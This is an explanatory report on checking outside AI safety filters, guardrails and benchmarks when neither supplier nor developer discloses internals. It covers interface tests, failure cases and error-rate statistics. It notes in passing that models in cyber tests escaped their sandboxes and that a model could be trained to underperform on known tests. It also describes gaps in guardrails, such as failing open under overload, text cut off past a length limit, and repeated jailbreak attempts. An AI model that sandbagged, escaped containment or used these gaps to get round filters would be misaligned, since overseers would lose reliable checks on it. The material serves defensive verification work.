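# Verifying outside safety tools in an AI developer's systems without full disclosure

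## What is being checked, and what does each side keep hidden?

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models and offer them to the public, often build safety components from outside suppliers into their systems. A supplier may be a company, a non-profit, a research group or a government body. Some components block harm, such as a filter for dangerous content or a list of known illegal images. Others measure the model, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) or a simulated computer network in which the model tries to carry out a cyberattack. A developer that relies on such a component needs to know that it works. The most direct check would be to inspect both systems, but usually at least one side refuses to allow this.

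A supplier might sell an AI developer a content filter built on a classifier, a model that sorts content into harmful and harmless. The supplier delivers it as a sealed program that takes in content and returns a score, and will not share the classifier's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the examples it learned from. The developer will not share its own model or the logs of what its users write. As a result, the supplier cannot observe how well the filter works on the developer's user traffic, and the developer cannot find out why the filter flags particular content.

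Child protection has a real arrangement with the same parts. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company checks uploads with two tools from Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child abuse. One is a library of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and the other is a classifier for images that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI restricts the information from its abuse monitoring to trained experts on its own teams. Possessing or creating child sexual abuse material is a crime in the United States, so OpenAI may not use it, even in simulated form, to attack its own models in tests. The company complains that this makes its safeguards harder to validate.

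### Two families of components

A protective component blocks, flags or limits harmful use or behaviour. It usually operates between the user's request and the model's response. A filter can inspect the request, including any attached image, before it reaches the model. Other filters can inspect any calls the model may make to tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and the response before it is sent. A filter in any of these positions is a guardrail. Matching lists need no judgement about content, because software computes the hash of an uploaded file and looks for it in the list.

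Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes such a path in operation. Several classifiers run at once during a conversation, each checking for a particular kind of harm, and the company separately compares uploaded images with databases of known abuse material. When a classifier detects possible harm, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in narrow cases, stop the answer.

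Many organizations supply tools for this work. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build on its models, points to hash lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), matching technology from Meta and YouTube, and classifiers from Thorn and Google. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, reports in *Our Dynamic Lists* that its own list contains 3,224,085 hashes. Developers can also use protective tools before they train a model. Thorn (2025), for example, offers its matching and classifier tools for screening training data.

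An evaluation component measures a model, mostly in testing before release. Its central piece is the harness, the software that gives the model tasks, records what it does and passes the record to a grader, which may be a simple answer key, a human or another model. The scores inform decisions about release or extra safeguards. In a cyber test environment, the model gets live machines to break into and tools for doing so, so the component also includes the barriers that isolate the environment. In 2026, models under test got past such barriers and reached the open internet.

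The families differ in what they put at risk. A guardrail processes real users' messages and has to keep up with them. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, must process trillions of tokens (word fragments) with little extra computation or needless blocking. If a guardrail fails, a user gets a harmful answer or is denied a harmless one. An evaluation component can take days to run and doesn't need user data, but it may handle an unreleased model. If it fails, the people deciding whether to release the model are relying on a wrong number.

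### Four questions that people run together

"Does it work?" covers at least four questions, and evidence for one answer may be worthless for the others.

Compatibility means that the component works as specified when connected to this developer's systems. A hash list is no use to software that computes a different type of hash. A harness built for one answer format may score a good answer in another format as a failure.

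Correctness means that the component does what its supplier claims, at the stated error rates. A filter can err by flagging a harmless item (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to evaluations of a model, where a false negative is a failure to detect a dangerous capability the model has and a false positive is an overestimate of the danger.

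One example of such figures comes from a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). By August 2025, when Axios published *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic had begun running it on a limited share of user traffic. Anthropic reported that, on several hundred synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. For these figures to be consistent, nearly three quarters of the test prompts must have been concerning, a far higher share than in real traffic. Suppose, hypothetically, that one conversation in 10,000 is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones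 and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistaken. Once live, the classifier did wrongly flag some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A further step, which reviews summaries of several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

Integrity means that the component running is the one somebody checked, unaltered. The concern is that the system's operator may not be running it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers a developer who claims to run a publicly known guardrail around a private AI agent (a model that acts through tools) but skips the guardrail or runs a modified version, through negligence or on purpose. A user who receives only the answer cannot tell. Exemptions raise a similar difficulty. In a letter that US Senator Jeanne Shaheen published,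 OpenAI stated that it applies the hash filter of Take It Down, an NCMEC service against the spread of intimate images of minors, to all image uploads across its products, except for customers who meet stringent requirements. An outsider has no obvious way to observe which traffic the filter covers. Remote attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware that identifies the code loaded in it, is evidence of integrity but not of the code's quality.

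The remaining check is for harmful side effects. The component may leak data, give attackers a new way in, or contain behaviour that its supplier did not declare, such as a filter that lets everything through when a certain phrase appears. Accuracy tests can miss all of these, because a filter can classify every test item correctly while sending a copy of each to someone else. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that even a hardware-protected environment is not enough by itself, because code that one party cannot inspect and does not trust might copy that party's data out.

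### Who hides what, and why

| What stays hidden | Who hides it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The main model's weights, and the code that runs it | Developer | Trade secret; theft would give away a very large investment |
| A filter's weights and training examples | Supplier | Trade secret |
| Benchmark questions and answer keys | Supplier | The test loses its value once the developer knows them |
| Weapons knowledge behind a filter's criteria | Government supplier | Classification |
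| Conversations, uploads and logs | Developer | Users' privacy |
| The images behind a hash list | Supplier | The law, and protection of the victims |
| Weak points of the defences | Both | Attackers could use them |

Commercial motives explain only part of this, and they are probably the easiest part to deal with, since contracts and courts can compensate for a leaked trade secret with money. Nobody can make a leaked benchmark secret again. An evaluator who sends questions through the developer's ordinary interface gives them to the developer in plain text. Trask and colleagues grant that contracts and promises to keep no logs have long kept outside test prompts confidential, but object that the evaluator has to trust the developer and that questions can accidentally end up in later training data. They cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly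 half of the 31 models they examined. *Double Blind Evals* was written mostly by employees of Google and OpenMined, and its proposed remedy runs on OpenMined's software, so the remedy calls for more caution than the diagnosis.

Training on the test tasks may be deliberate rather than accidental. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for verification devices attached to AI hardware, describes how a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to underperform on them, so that it looked less capable than it is, or to behave safely only on them.

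Disclosing security details would weaken the protections being checked. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections around models that might help with weapons of mass destruction, but the published version leaves out proprietary information and details that could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues raise the same worry about giving outside testers access to safety classifiers. The testers would learn ways around the classifiers, which adversaries could use if the knowledge leaked. Full openness between supplier and developer would therefore create a security risk even if neither had commercial interests to protect.

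Some parties have found ways to work together without revealing their secrets. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude, Anthropic's model, in a secure environment, then drew up a list of risk indicators at a classification level that they could share. Anthropic would not show NNSA its users' conversations, so it generated synthetic test prompts from NNSA examples, ran the classifier on them and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the scores against the expected labels, and the two repeated the cycle to improve precision. IWF lets companies that make detection tools compute their own hashes from its images inside a secure environment, without accessing or storing the images.

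### How much one side lets the other see

Specialists use three terms for the amount of disclosure, mostly when discussing AI models. Black-box access means only sending inputs and observing outputs. Grey-box access adds partial information about the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, or substantial documents about how it was developed. White-box access means access to the full internals, including weights and architecture.

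Sources define the access tiers differently. Charnock and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further on one's own data) as white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, takes its tiers from Charnock and colleagues but puts fine-tuning in the grey-box tier. It also includes training data in white-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with source code and the developer's internal test results. Two parties who agree on "grey-box access" in a contract should therefore list what it includes.

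The same scale applies to a supplier's filter. With black-box access, the developer submits content and reads the verdict. Grey-box access might add the raw score behind the verdict, the threshold at which the filter flags content, and a description of the training data. White-box access would include the classifier's weights and code. Each step makes some faults easier to find but also reveals more, sometimes more than the owner intends. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that a tester may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture from the word probabilities it returns.

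### Auditing the model and checking the tool

Most writing on outside scrutiny of AI concerns an outsider who examines the developer's model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the leading developers, divides these third-party assessments by function. In confirmation, the outsider reviews or repeats the developer's own tests. Repeating them may require a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. In an assessment of robustness, the outsider applies its own methods or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would, and needs a representative model to do so. In supplementation, the outsider helps the developer rather than scrutinizing it, lending expertise or capacity the developer lacks and designing tests for its internal use. NNSA's work on the nuclear classifier comes closest to supplementation, although it produced a filter as well as tests.

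Checking a supplier's tool reverses the roles. The developer, or someone acting for it, wants to repeat the supplier's tests of the filter and attack the filter with its own methods, but doing so involves information the supplier keeps secret. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that perfect replication may be infeasible where it would reveal a company's sensitive techniques. It is referring to developers' techniques, but a supplier of filters could make the same argument.

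With evaluation components, both checks happen at once. An outside group that runs a private benchmark on an unreleased model is auditing the developer. The developer will be held accountable for the score, so it has good reason to check that the benchmark's questions are sound and its grader is accurate. Each side needs to see what the other is protecting. Hurel and colleagues report that developers have several fears, including leaked intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering with the model. The evaluator is worried about exposing its questions.

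The developer has the stronger bargaining position. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside access to leading models is often black-box only and depends on the developer's discretion, and that evaluators have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. An evaluator who wants to keep its questions private could in principle ask for a copy of the model and run the test on its own computers, as anyone can with a model whose weights are public. But Trask and colleagues know of no case in which the developer of a leading closed model has handed over unprotected weights for that purpose.

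## How is an outside component tested for compatibility, and retested when it changes?

A supplier and a developer can test whether their systems work together without examining the internals of either one, because compatibility depends on the messages that pass between them, which both sides can see. The usual steps come from ordinary software engineering. They begin with a written description of the connection and end with full release, and each step exposes the component to more real use than the one before.

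### From written interface to full release

The interface specification sets out which messages each side sends, in what format and how fast. Microsoft publishes one for Copilot Studio, which companies use to build AI agents and can connect to an outside threat detector. Before an agent uses a tool, such as one that sends email, it sends the detector the user's request, a description of the tool and the values it intends to pass. The detector must reply in under 1,000 milliseconds, and the only required field in its reply indicates whether to block the action. The supplier does not have to disclose its detection method.

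The specification also determines what data the supplier receives. According to Microsoft, the agent shares recent chat history, the outputs of earlier tools and the user's identity with the supplier, which may store this data outside the customer's region.

A written interface specification can contain mistakes. In Microsoft's example message, the field for earlier tool results is "previousToolOutputs", but the reference table spells it "previousToolsOutputs". The field is optional, so a detector built from the table would probably raise no error when it failed to read those results.

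Conformance tests catch mistakes like this. The developer sends prepared messages whose correct answers both sides know, including some with missing fields, unknown extra fields or excessive length. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* describes a very small test of this kind, in which customers send a fixed phrase that always produces a "Block" decision. If the agent then displays an error, the connection to the detector and back works. The phrase doesn't test how well the detector recognizes a real attack.

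The next step is a trial on recorded or synthetic traffic. Recorded conversations contain things that the makers of synthetic traffic would not think to invent, such as half a spreadsheet pasted in the middle of a question, but privacy rules may forbid their use. Synthetic traffic, which Anthropic used with the NNSA, avoids the privacy problem.

In shadow running, the component receives a copy of live traffic and returns verdicts that the developer logs but does not act on. The developer learns how the component performs under real load and what share of traffic it would block, and can give the supplier the counts without disclosing the conversations. Shadow running can't show how users react to a block, or whether the blocking itself works.

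A component can also end up in this state by accident. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* describes how the security company's detector connects to Microsoft's interface, which accepts only "allow" or "block" for the whole action. If a customer sets a rule to rewrite part of a request, the detector reports the match but lets the request through unchanged.

In a limited release, the component acts on a small share of traffic, as Anthropic's nuclear classifier did at first. Full release follows if error counts, delays and complaints stay within limits the two sides set beforehand. The developer should keep the previous version ready to restore.

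### What breaks

Failures that produce no crash or error message are harder to deal with than those that do. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes failures in gateways, the software that passes requests between applications and several model providers. In one case, two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the second erased the first one's addition. Every request still returned the web's standard code for success. Pandey and Singh, who work for a vendor called Metriqual, noticed the fault only because their benchmark for long conversations gave unexpectedly low scores. The case shows how a gateway fault can be mistaken for a weakness in the model, though the catalogue's five entries are too few to show how common such faults are.

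Message formats can cause problems in both a guardrail's input and its output. Many guardrails are themselves language models, trained on conversations in a particular chat template, the layout that marks who is speaking. A guardrail given a different layout will usually still answer, perhaps less reliably, with no sign of an error. Its answers can also be hard for software to read. *ThinkGuard* (2025) reports that LLaMA Guard 2 sometimes returned conflicting or repeated labels, and that Aegis Guard added unrelated political text. WildGuard returned only "safe" or "unsafe", which is too little for a developer that treats fraud and self-harm differently. The developer also needs a rule for handling verdicts that its software cannot parse.

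Every guardrail has a limit on how much text it can read at once. If the software cuts off longer text without warning, a harmful request at the end of a long document goes unread. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends flagging text that fills more than 85% of the limit.

Streamed output, which users see as the model writes it, forces a choice between delay and protection. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that a guardrail working on a stream has to judge without the words still to come. Products handle this differently:

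- Cisco AI Defense holds back the first 1,024 bytes by default and then scans again whenever the text has grown by at least 500 characters. These mid-stream scans look only for fixed text patterns and do not consult the product's language-model judge.
- *SentGuard* (2026), a research system, checks each completed sentence before releasing it. In its own tests it caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 7.41%, which would be high for a public chatbot.
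- TYPO3's *ADR-086*, a design record for a web publishing system, specifies a check after the stream has ended and concedes that "This is an audit, not enforcement". The check covers at most 50,000 bytes.

A supplier's error rates for complete answers therefore don't carry over to streamed ones.

Making several tool calls at once adds a further difficulty. The stream carries the calls in numbered pieces. Pandey and Singh describe a numbering fault that merged two calls into one malformed call. A guardrail placed after that fault would inspect an action the model never proposed.

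Problems with languages and score thresholds are easier to overlook because nothing malfunctions. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a user of Microsoft's filter reports many more false alarms in French than in English. This is one person's experience, but a developer can easily check for the same pattern by running translated test items. A threshold is meaningful only for the version it was chosen for. After retraining, a text that used to score 0.85 might score 0.75 and fall below a threshold of 0.80.

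Guardrails also add delay. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, notes that delays add up when checks run one after another, whereas parallel checks take only as long as the slowest one. It also warns that teams often give guardrails a fraction of the main model's computing capacity, so the guardrails become overloaded first when traffic surges. Load tests should therefore run with the guardrails switched on.

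When no verdict arrives, a system can fail open, letting the traffic through, or fail closed, blocking it. Copilot Studio fails open by default. Microsoft's preview documentation describes an option to block instead, but according to a note on the same page, the agent lets the tool run if it receives no decision within one second. Administrators who rely on the blocking option should disconnect the detector and check whether the tool still runs. Failing open also gives attackers an incentive to overload the guardrail.

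Sometimes the component never runs. Copilot Studio skips external detection for its older "classic" agents. CodSpeed, a performance-testing service, lists a fix to LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, for guardrails that did not run on responses sent in one piece rather than streamed. Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* collects similar bug reports. That page is anonymous and weak evidence, but checking for the problem takes little effort. The developer sends a known harmful item through every route, streamed and unstreamed, and through every kind of agent and upload.

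Two components can each appear to work and still cause harm together. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes custom guardrails that returned the entire request instead of a short verdict. LiteLLM logged these replies without removing internal data, which exposed API keys, which work like passwords, to anyone with access to the logs. The bug blocked no calls, and tests that checked only the verdicts would have missed it because the problem was the extra data returned with them.

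### Stating what each side relies on

Many of these failures begin with an assumption that one side made and the other didn't know about. Engineers of safety-critical machines handle this with assumption-and-guarantee contracts. The supplier states its assumptions about the component's surroundings and guarantees what the component will do if they hold. The developer checks the assumptions against its own system. If one is false, the guarantee that depends on it no longer applies, however good the component is.

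In the car industry, a supplier can develop a part for reuse without knowing which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls this a "safety element out of context" and covers it in a clause of its tenth part (ISO, 2012). ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, explains the procedure. The supplier guesses the safety requirements, builds to them, assembles evidence that the part meets them, and writes a safety manual with its "assumptions of use". The company that integrates the part must compare the guessed requirements with its real ones and check that the assumptions hold. If they don't, it must add other safety measures or choose another part. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* requires integrators of the firm's chips to verify and fulfil all assumptions.

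Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, use the example of software that moves a wheel loader's lifting arm to a preset position. They separate strong contracts, which must hold in every machine, from weak ones, which apply only in some. One strong contract requires a speed limit setting of at most 20 km/h and guarantees that the software switches off above the chosen limit. A weak contract guarantees that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of its target if the angle sensor and the hydraulics are accurate enough.

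They then fit the same software to two machines. A giant loader used on closed sites does not meet the assumptions behind the software's accuracy guarantee, but its work does not need that precision, so the missing guarantee does not affect safety. A small loader that also works in public places does need the precision, so it gets a better sensor and a check against corruption of the stored position. Whether the software's accuracy guarantee holds therefore depends only on its surroundings.

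The method suits closed components because the developer can check most assumptions without seeing inside. The guarantees are harder to check this way. ISO 26262 supports them with audits and assessments of how the supplier worked, and ZVEI warns that third-party "black-box" software is harder to include when its development process is unknown. AI guardrails often come with much less evidence than a certified car part.

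The contract below is for an imaginary sealed guardrail that screens prompts. All the numbers are invented.

| The supplier assumes | The supplier guarantees | The developer checks by |
|---|---|---|
| Requests use format version 3 and label who wrote each message | A verdict of "allow" or "block", a score and a release number, with nothing else | Sending 500 prepared requests, some malformed |
| At most 8,000 tokens per request, by the supplier's count | The guardrail reads the whole text and returns an error for anything longer | Placing a known harmful sentence at the start, middle and end of long texts |
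| At most 400 requests per second for each running copy | 99% of verdicts within 150 milliseconds | Load-testing above peak traffic |
| Text in English, French or German, with a block threshold of 0.80 | At most 4% of harmful and 0.2% of harmless requests misjudged | Measuring the languages in its own traffic; the error rates need separate tests |
| The developer blocks if no verdict arrives within 300 milliseconds | No unscreened prompt reaches the model during an outage | Disconnecting the guardrail |

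Suppose the developer receives 900 requests per second at peak, and one in a hundred contains about 30,000 tokens. It has to split those requests into pieces that overlap by, say, 200 tokens, so that a harmful sentence at a cut still appears whole in one piece. The first piece covers 8,000 tokens and each further piece adds 7,800, so each long request needs four pieces. The load rises to 891 + (9 × 4) = 927 requests per second. Three copies of the guardrail can handle 1,200, but if one fails, the remaining two can handle only 800, so the developer needs four copies.

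Splitting also gives a harmless long document four chances to trigger a false alarm. If the errors are independent, its risk rises from 0.2% to about 0.8%. This estimate assumes the supplier's rate holds for fragments as well as whole requests, which the developer would have to ask the supplier about.

Suppose also that 6% of the traffic is in Portuguese, which the contract's guarantee doesn't cover. The developer then needs either a second filter for those users or an extension of the guarantee. It found all this out using only statistics about its own traffic, and the supplier disclosed no weights.

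### When the validator trusts the wrong document

In July 2024 a protective component from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world because two of its parts were built for different numbers of inputs. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The failures disrupted hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February of that year, when the company added a new type of detection rule to its sensor, the program that watches for attacks on each machine. The new type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The company's fixed set of 12 automated test cases didn't catch the mismatch because every rule in them had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to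 read the missing value. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had wildcards in that field, and they worked.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. Its validator had approved the rule after checking it against a definition that listed 21 inputs. The sensor's own list had fewer than 21 values, so when it tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and crashed the operating system.

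In contract terms, the rule assumed 21 inputs, but the surrounding software provided only 20. The validator checked that assumption against a document rather than the running code. A developer can make the same mistake by checking a guardrail only against its written interface, or by using test messages that leave optional fields empty.

Certification also left a gap. CrowdStrike had each new version of the sensor certified through Microsoft's hardware testing programme with the rule files current at the time, but sent out later rule files as configuration data, without a new sensor release. Many AI components also separate the program from its configuration, so a supplier can change a block list, a threshold or a guardrail's instructions without changing the program that the developer tested.

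The company now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. Tests include a specific value for every field. The company sends new rules first to a small trial group and then to successively larger groups, pausing at each stage to collect data. Customers can choose when and where they receive updates. This is the company's own account, though it also hired two outside firms to review the code.

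### Updates and full retests

A test result applies to one version of a component. The developer can pin that version, meaning its systems keep using it until somebody approves another. Pinning is simple for a file on the developer's own machines, where a digital signature shows that the file came from the supplier and has not changed since. For configuration tools, ZVEI recommends comparing a file's checksum (a short number computed from its contents) with a separate database to catch wrong or corrupted versions. Neither check detects a fault in what the supplier released, such as the one in the CrowdStrike update that crashed the Windows machines.

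Pinning is weaker when the guardrail runs on the supplier's servers. The developer sees a version number in the reply and has to trust it. The developer can also send the same few hundred test items every night and look for changed scores. This would reveal many changes, but it would miss one that affects only content outside the test set.

The interface can change as well. Microsoft asks suppliers of threat detectors to tolerate unexpected fields and not to reject requests with a new version number, since it currently treats all versions as compatible. This keeps detectors working after an interface change, but one that ignores a new field may miss information relevant to the risk.

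Delaying updates to protective components is risky, because a new attack may already be spreading. CrowdStrike used separate rule files so that it could respond quickly. Still, sending the July 2024 update to a few machines first, even briefly, would have exposed the fault, since the crash came the next time the operating system reported the relevant kind of activity. Automatic rollback, which restores the old version when errors rise, has to run somewhere the failure can't reach, because a fault can leave computers stuck in a loop of restarts, as happened to many of those affected in July 2024.

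For each update, the developer runs regression tests, which repeat its earlier tests and compare the results item by item. Overall accuracy can stay the same even if the new version misses ten attacks that the old one blocked, because it may also block ten that previously got through.

Šljivo and colleagues give a rule for how much to reassess after a change. If the supplier only adds an assumption, the parties need to reassess only the contracts about the same kind of behaviour, such as timing. If the design of the component or the system around it changes, they must reassess all the contracts. By that rule, a guardrail would need a full retest after retraining, a new threshold or a new chat template, and also when the developer adds a language, product or type of upload. New entries in a hash list need less testing, though the CrowdStrike case is a reason to test even data-only updates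 in the running software before release.

When the developer replaces its model, the guardrail needs a full retest even if it hasn't changed. The new model may accept longer prompts than the guardrail can process, format its tool calls differently, or write in a style missing from the guardrail's training examples.

A new model can also break an evaluation component. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with their in-house evaluations. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models but left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it wanted to use its tools with minimal modifications and o3-pro did not work with the API that those tools best supported (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

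## What can testing from the outside prove about a closed safety filter?

A filter that connects properly can still make poor decisions. When the supplier keeps its weights and code secret, the developer can measure its error rates through black-box acceptance testing. The developer sends the filter requests whose correct verdicts people have already agreed on, then compares the number of mistakes with a limit that both sides set beforehand. It needs a set of harmful requests to measure misses and a set of harmless ones to measure false alarms.

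Testing from the outside can put an upper limit on how often a closed filter fails on requests of the kind tested. It reveals much less about how the filter handles requests designed to defeat it. A dishonest supplier can also hide behaviour that no feasible amount of testing would find.

### How much a clean run supports

Suppose the filter misses a fraction p of harmful requests. It catches any one test item with probability 1 − p, and all of n independent items with probability (1 − p)^n. If it does catch all n, the developer can reject with 95% confidence any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. The largest value the developer cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n.

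If a filter misses nothing in 300 tests, the result supports a claim that its miss rate is at most about 1%. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact minimums as 299 and 2,995. A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%. The supplier may then want to fix the fault and repeat the same 300 tests, but a second run without a miss would prove little, because the supplier would have adapted the filter to those items.

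Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in 1983 and, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), stressed that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to sets of test prompts for AI models. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have no failures on a well-known set of 313 prompts 73.1% of the time. The largest of the eight sets it reviews has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result on it supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.14%.

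The bound holds only if the test cases are independent and come from the traffic that matters. Ten rewordings of one request tend to pass or fail together, so they may provide little more evidence than one test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds a similar problem in developers' published results. One OpenAI figure comes from repeated attempts at a single task, which do not count as separate cases in the formula. A result of 0% reported without the number of trials may not mean zero failures, since the developer may have rounded it.

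The developer can easily draw harmless test cases from real traffic, if privacy rules allow it, but drawing harmful ones may be impractical. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the developer would have to search about 30 million requests to find 300. In practice, the developer writes harmful cases or collects them elsewhere, and the bound then applies only to that collection. Someone still has to judge how well the collection resembles real misuse, because the formula doesn't measure that.

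### Rare harm and false alarms

A filter with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms, as the arithmetic for the nuclear-content classifier showed. The share of false alarms rises as harmful requests become rarer. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would catch 95 of the 100 harmful requests and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be 95 in roughly 10,095, or less than 1%.

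For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000. To support that rate, the developer would need to run about 315,000 harmless requests through the filter without a false alarm. Recorded traffic makes this feasible, because nearly all of it is harmless and people have to review only the requests the filter flags.

The number of alarms is also a poor guide to the number of harmful requests. In the example, the filter flags about 0.1% of traffic, a hundred times the true share of harmful requests. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that when violations are rare, false positives distort estimates based on alarm counts far more than misses do.

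Since developers rarely know the true rate of harm, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. In its hypothetical example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. The defence's precision is 47.6% when attacks make up 1% of traffic and 8.3% when they make up 0.1%.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in detectors that watch for hijacked AI agents. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision depended as much on which harmless cases the test included as on how rare the attacks were, so a supplier that quotes a false-positive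 rate should also describe the harmless cases in its test.

### Choosing the threshold

A filter with a lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. The figures below are invented and show one filter at different thresholds on the same 10 million requests.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed, out of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
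| Low | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |

The best choice depends on what an alarm does. 100,000 false alarms may be tolerable if each one only sends the request to a slower second check, but probably not if each one blocks the user.

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. *ExpGuard* (2026) compares safety filters at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, using prompts about finance, medicine and law. At that setting, three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and one of NVIDIA's Aegis Guard caught between 22.7% and 43.5% of the harmful prompts.

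A developer that receives only "allow" or "block" can't move the threshold to make this comparison, so it has good reason to ask for the score as well. It should then test at the threshold it plans to use. In the study of hijacked agents, a second detector's threshold was also meant to catch 80% of attacks, but the detector caught only 68.2% of those in the test data.

### When an attacker chooses the input

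The 3/n bound applies to requests that arrive by chance, but an attacker keeps trying until something gets through. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000, a rate consistent with 3,000 tests without a miss, and each reworded attempt has the same independent chance of success. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Other people can copy the successful wording, and the filter will probably miss every copy. Its miss rate on real attacks could approach 100% even though the original test was sound.

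Skilled testers can attack the filter before release. If they can't get past it after a long effort, that is useful evidence of how well it resists attackers with similar skills and resources, but no formula converts that evidence into the filter's failure rate against other attackers.

Ordinary users can invalidate the bound too. When a news event or a new product changes what they ask about, the old sample no longer represents them. The developer can draw fresh samples at regular intervals, though each describes only the period it came from.

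Theory also gives a reason to expect gaps in small, fast filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The paper acknowledges that the model it constructs may behave in contrived ways, so the result doesn't show how products on sale perform. It does rule out a general guarantee that a fast filter can protect every model.

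### How filters did in independent comparisons

Much of the published evidence comes from suppliers. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) point out in *BELLS-O* that one index of 24 guardrails was produced by a vendor whose own products lead most of its categories. They sell no guardrails themselves and had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including general-purpose language models that they asked to act as filters.

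The test for plainly harmful requests ran the same 1,400 prompts five times, with 100 prompts in each of 11 categories of harm and 300 harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did best in its strict mode, catching 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagging none of the harmless ones. But the test included only 300 harmless prompts, and repeating them added no new cases. The true false-positive rate could be about 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day on the service with 10 million daily requests.

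Results were worse for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Waibl and colleagues also included harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Specialized detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of these, against 14.2% for the general-purpose models. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. A supplier could reply that its product is meant to flag the jailbreak style even when the request is harmless, so the two sides need to agree on what counts as an error before they test.

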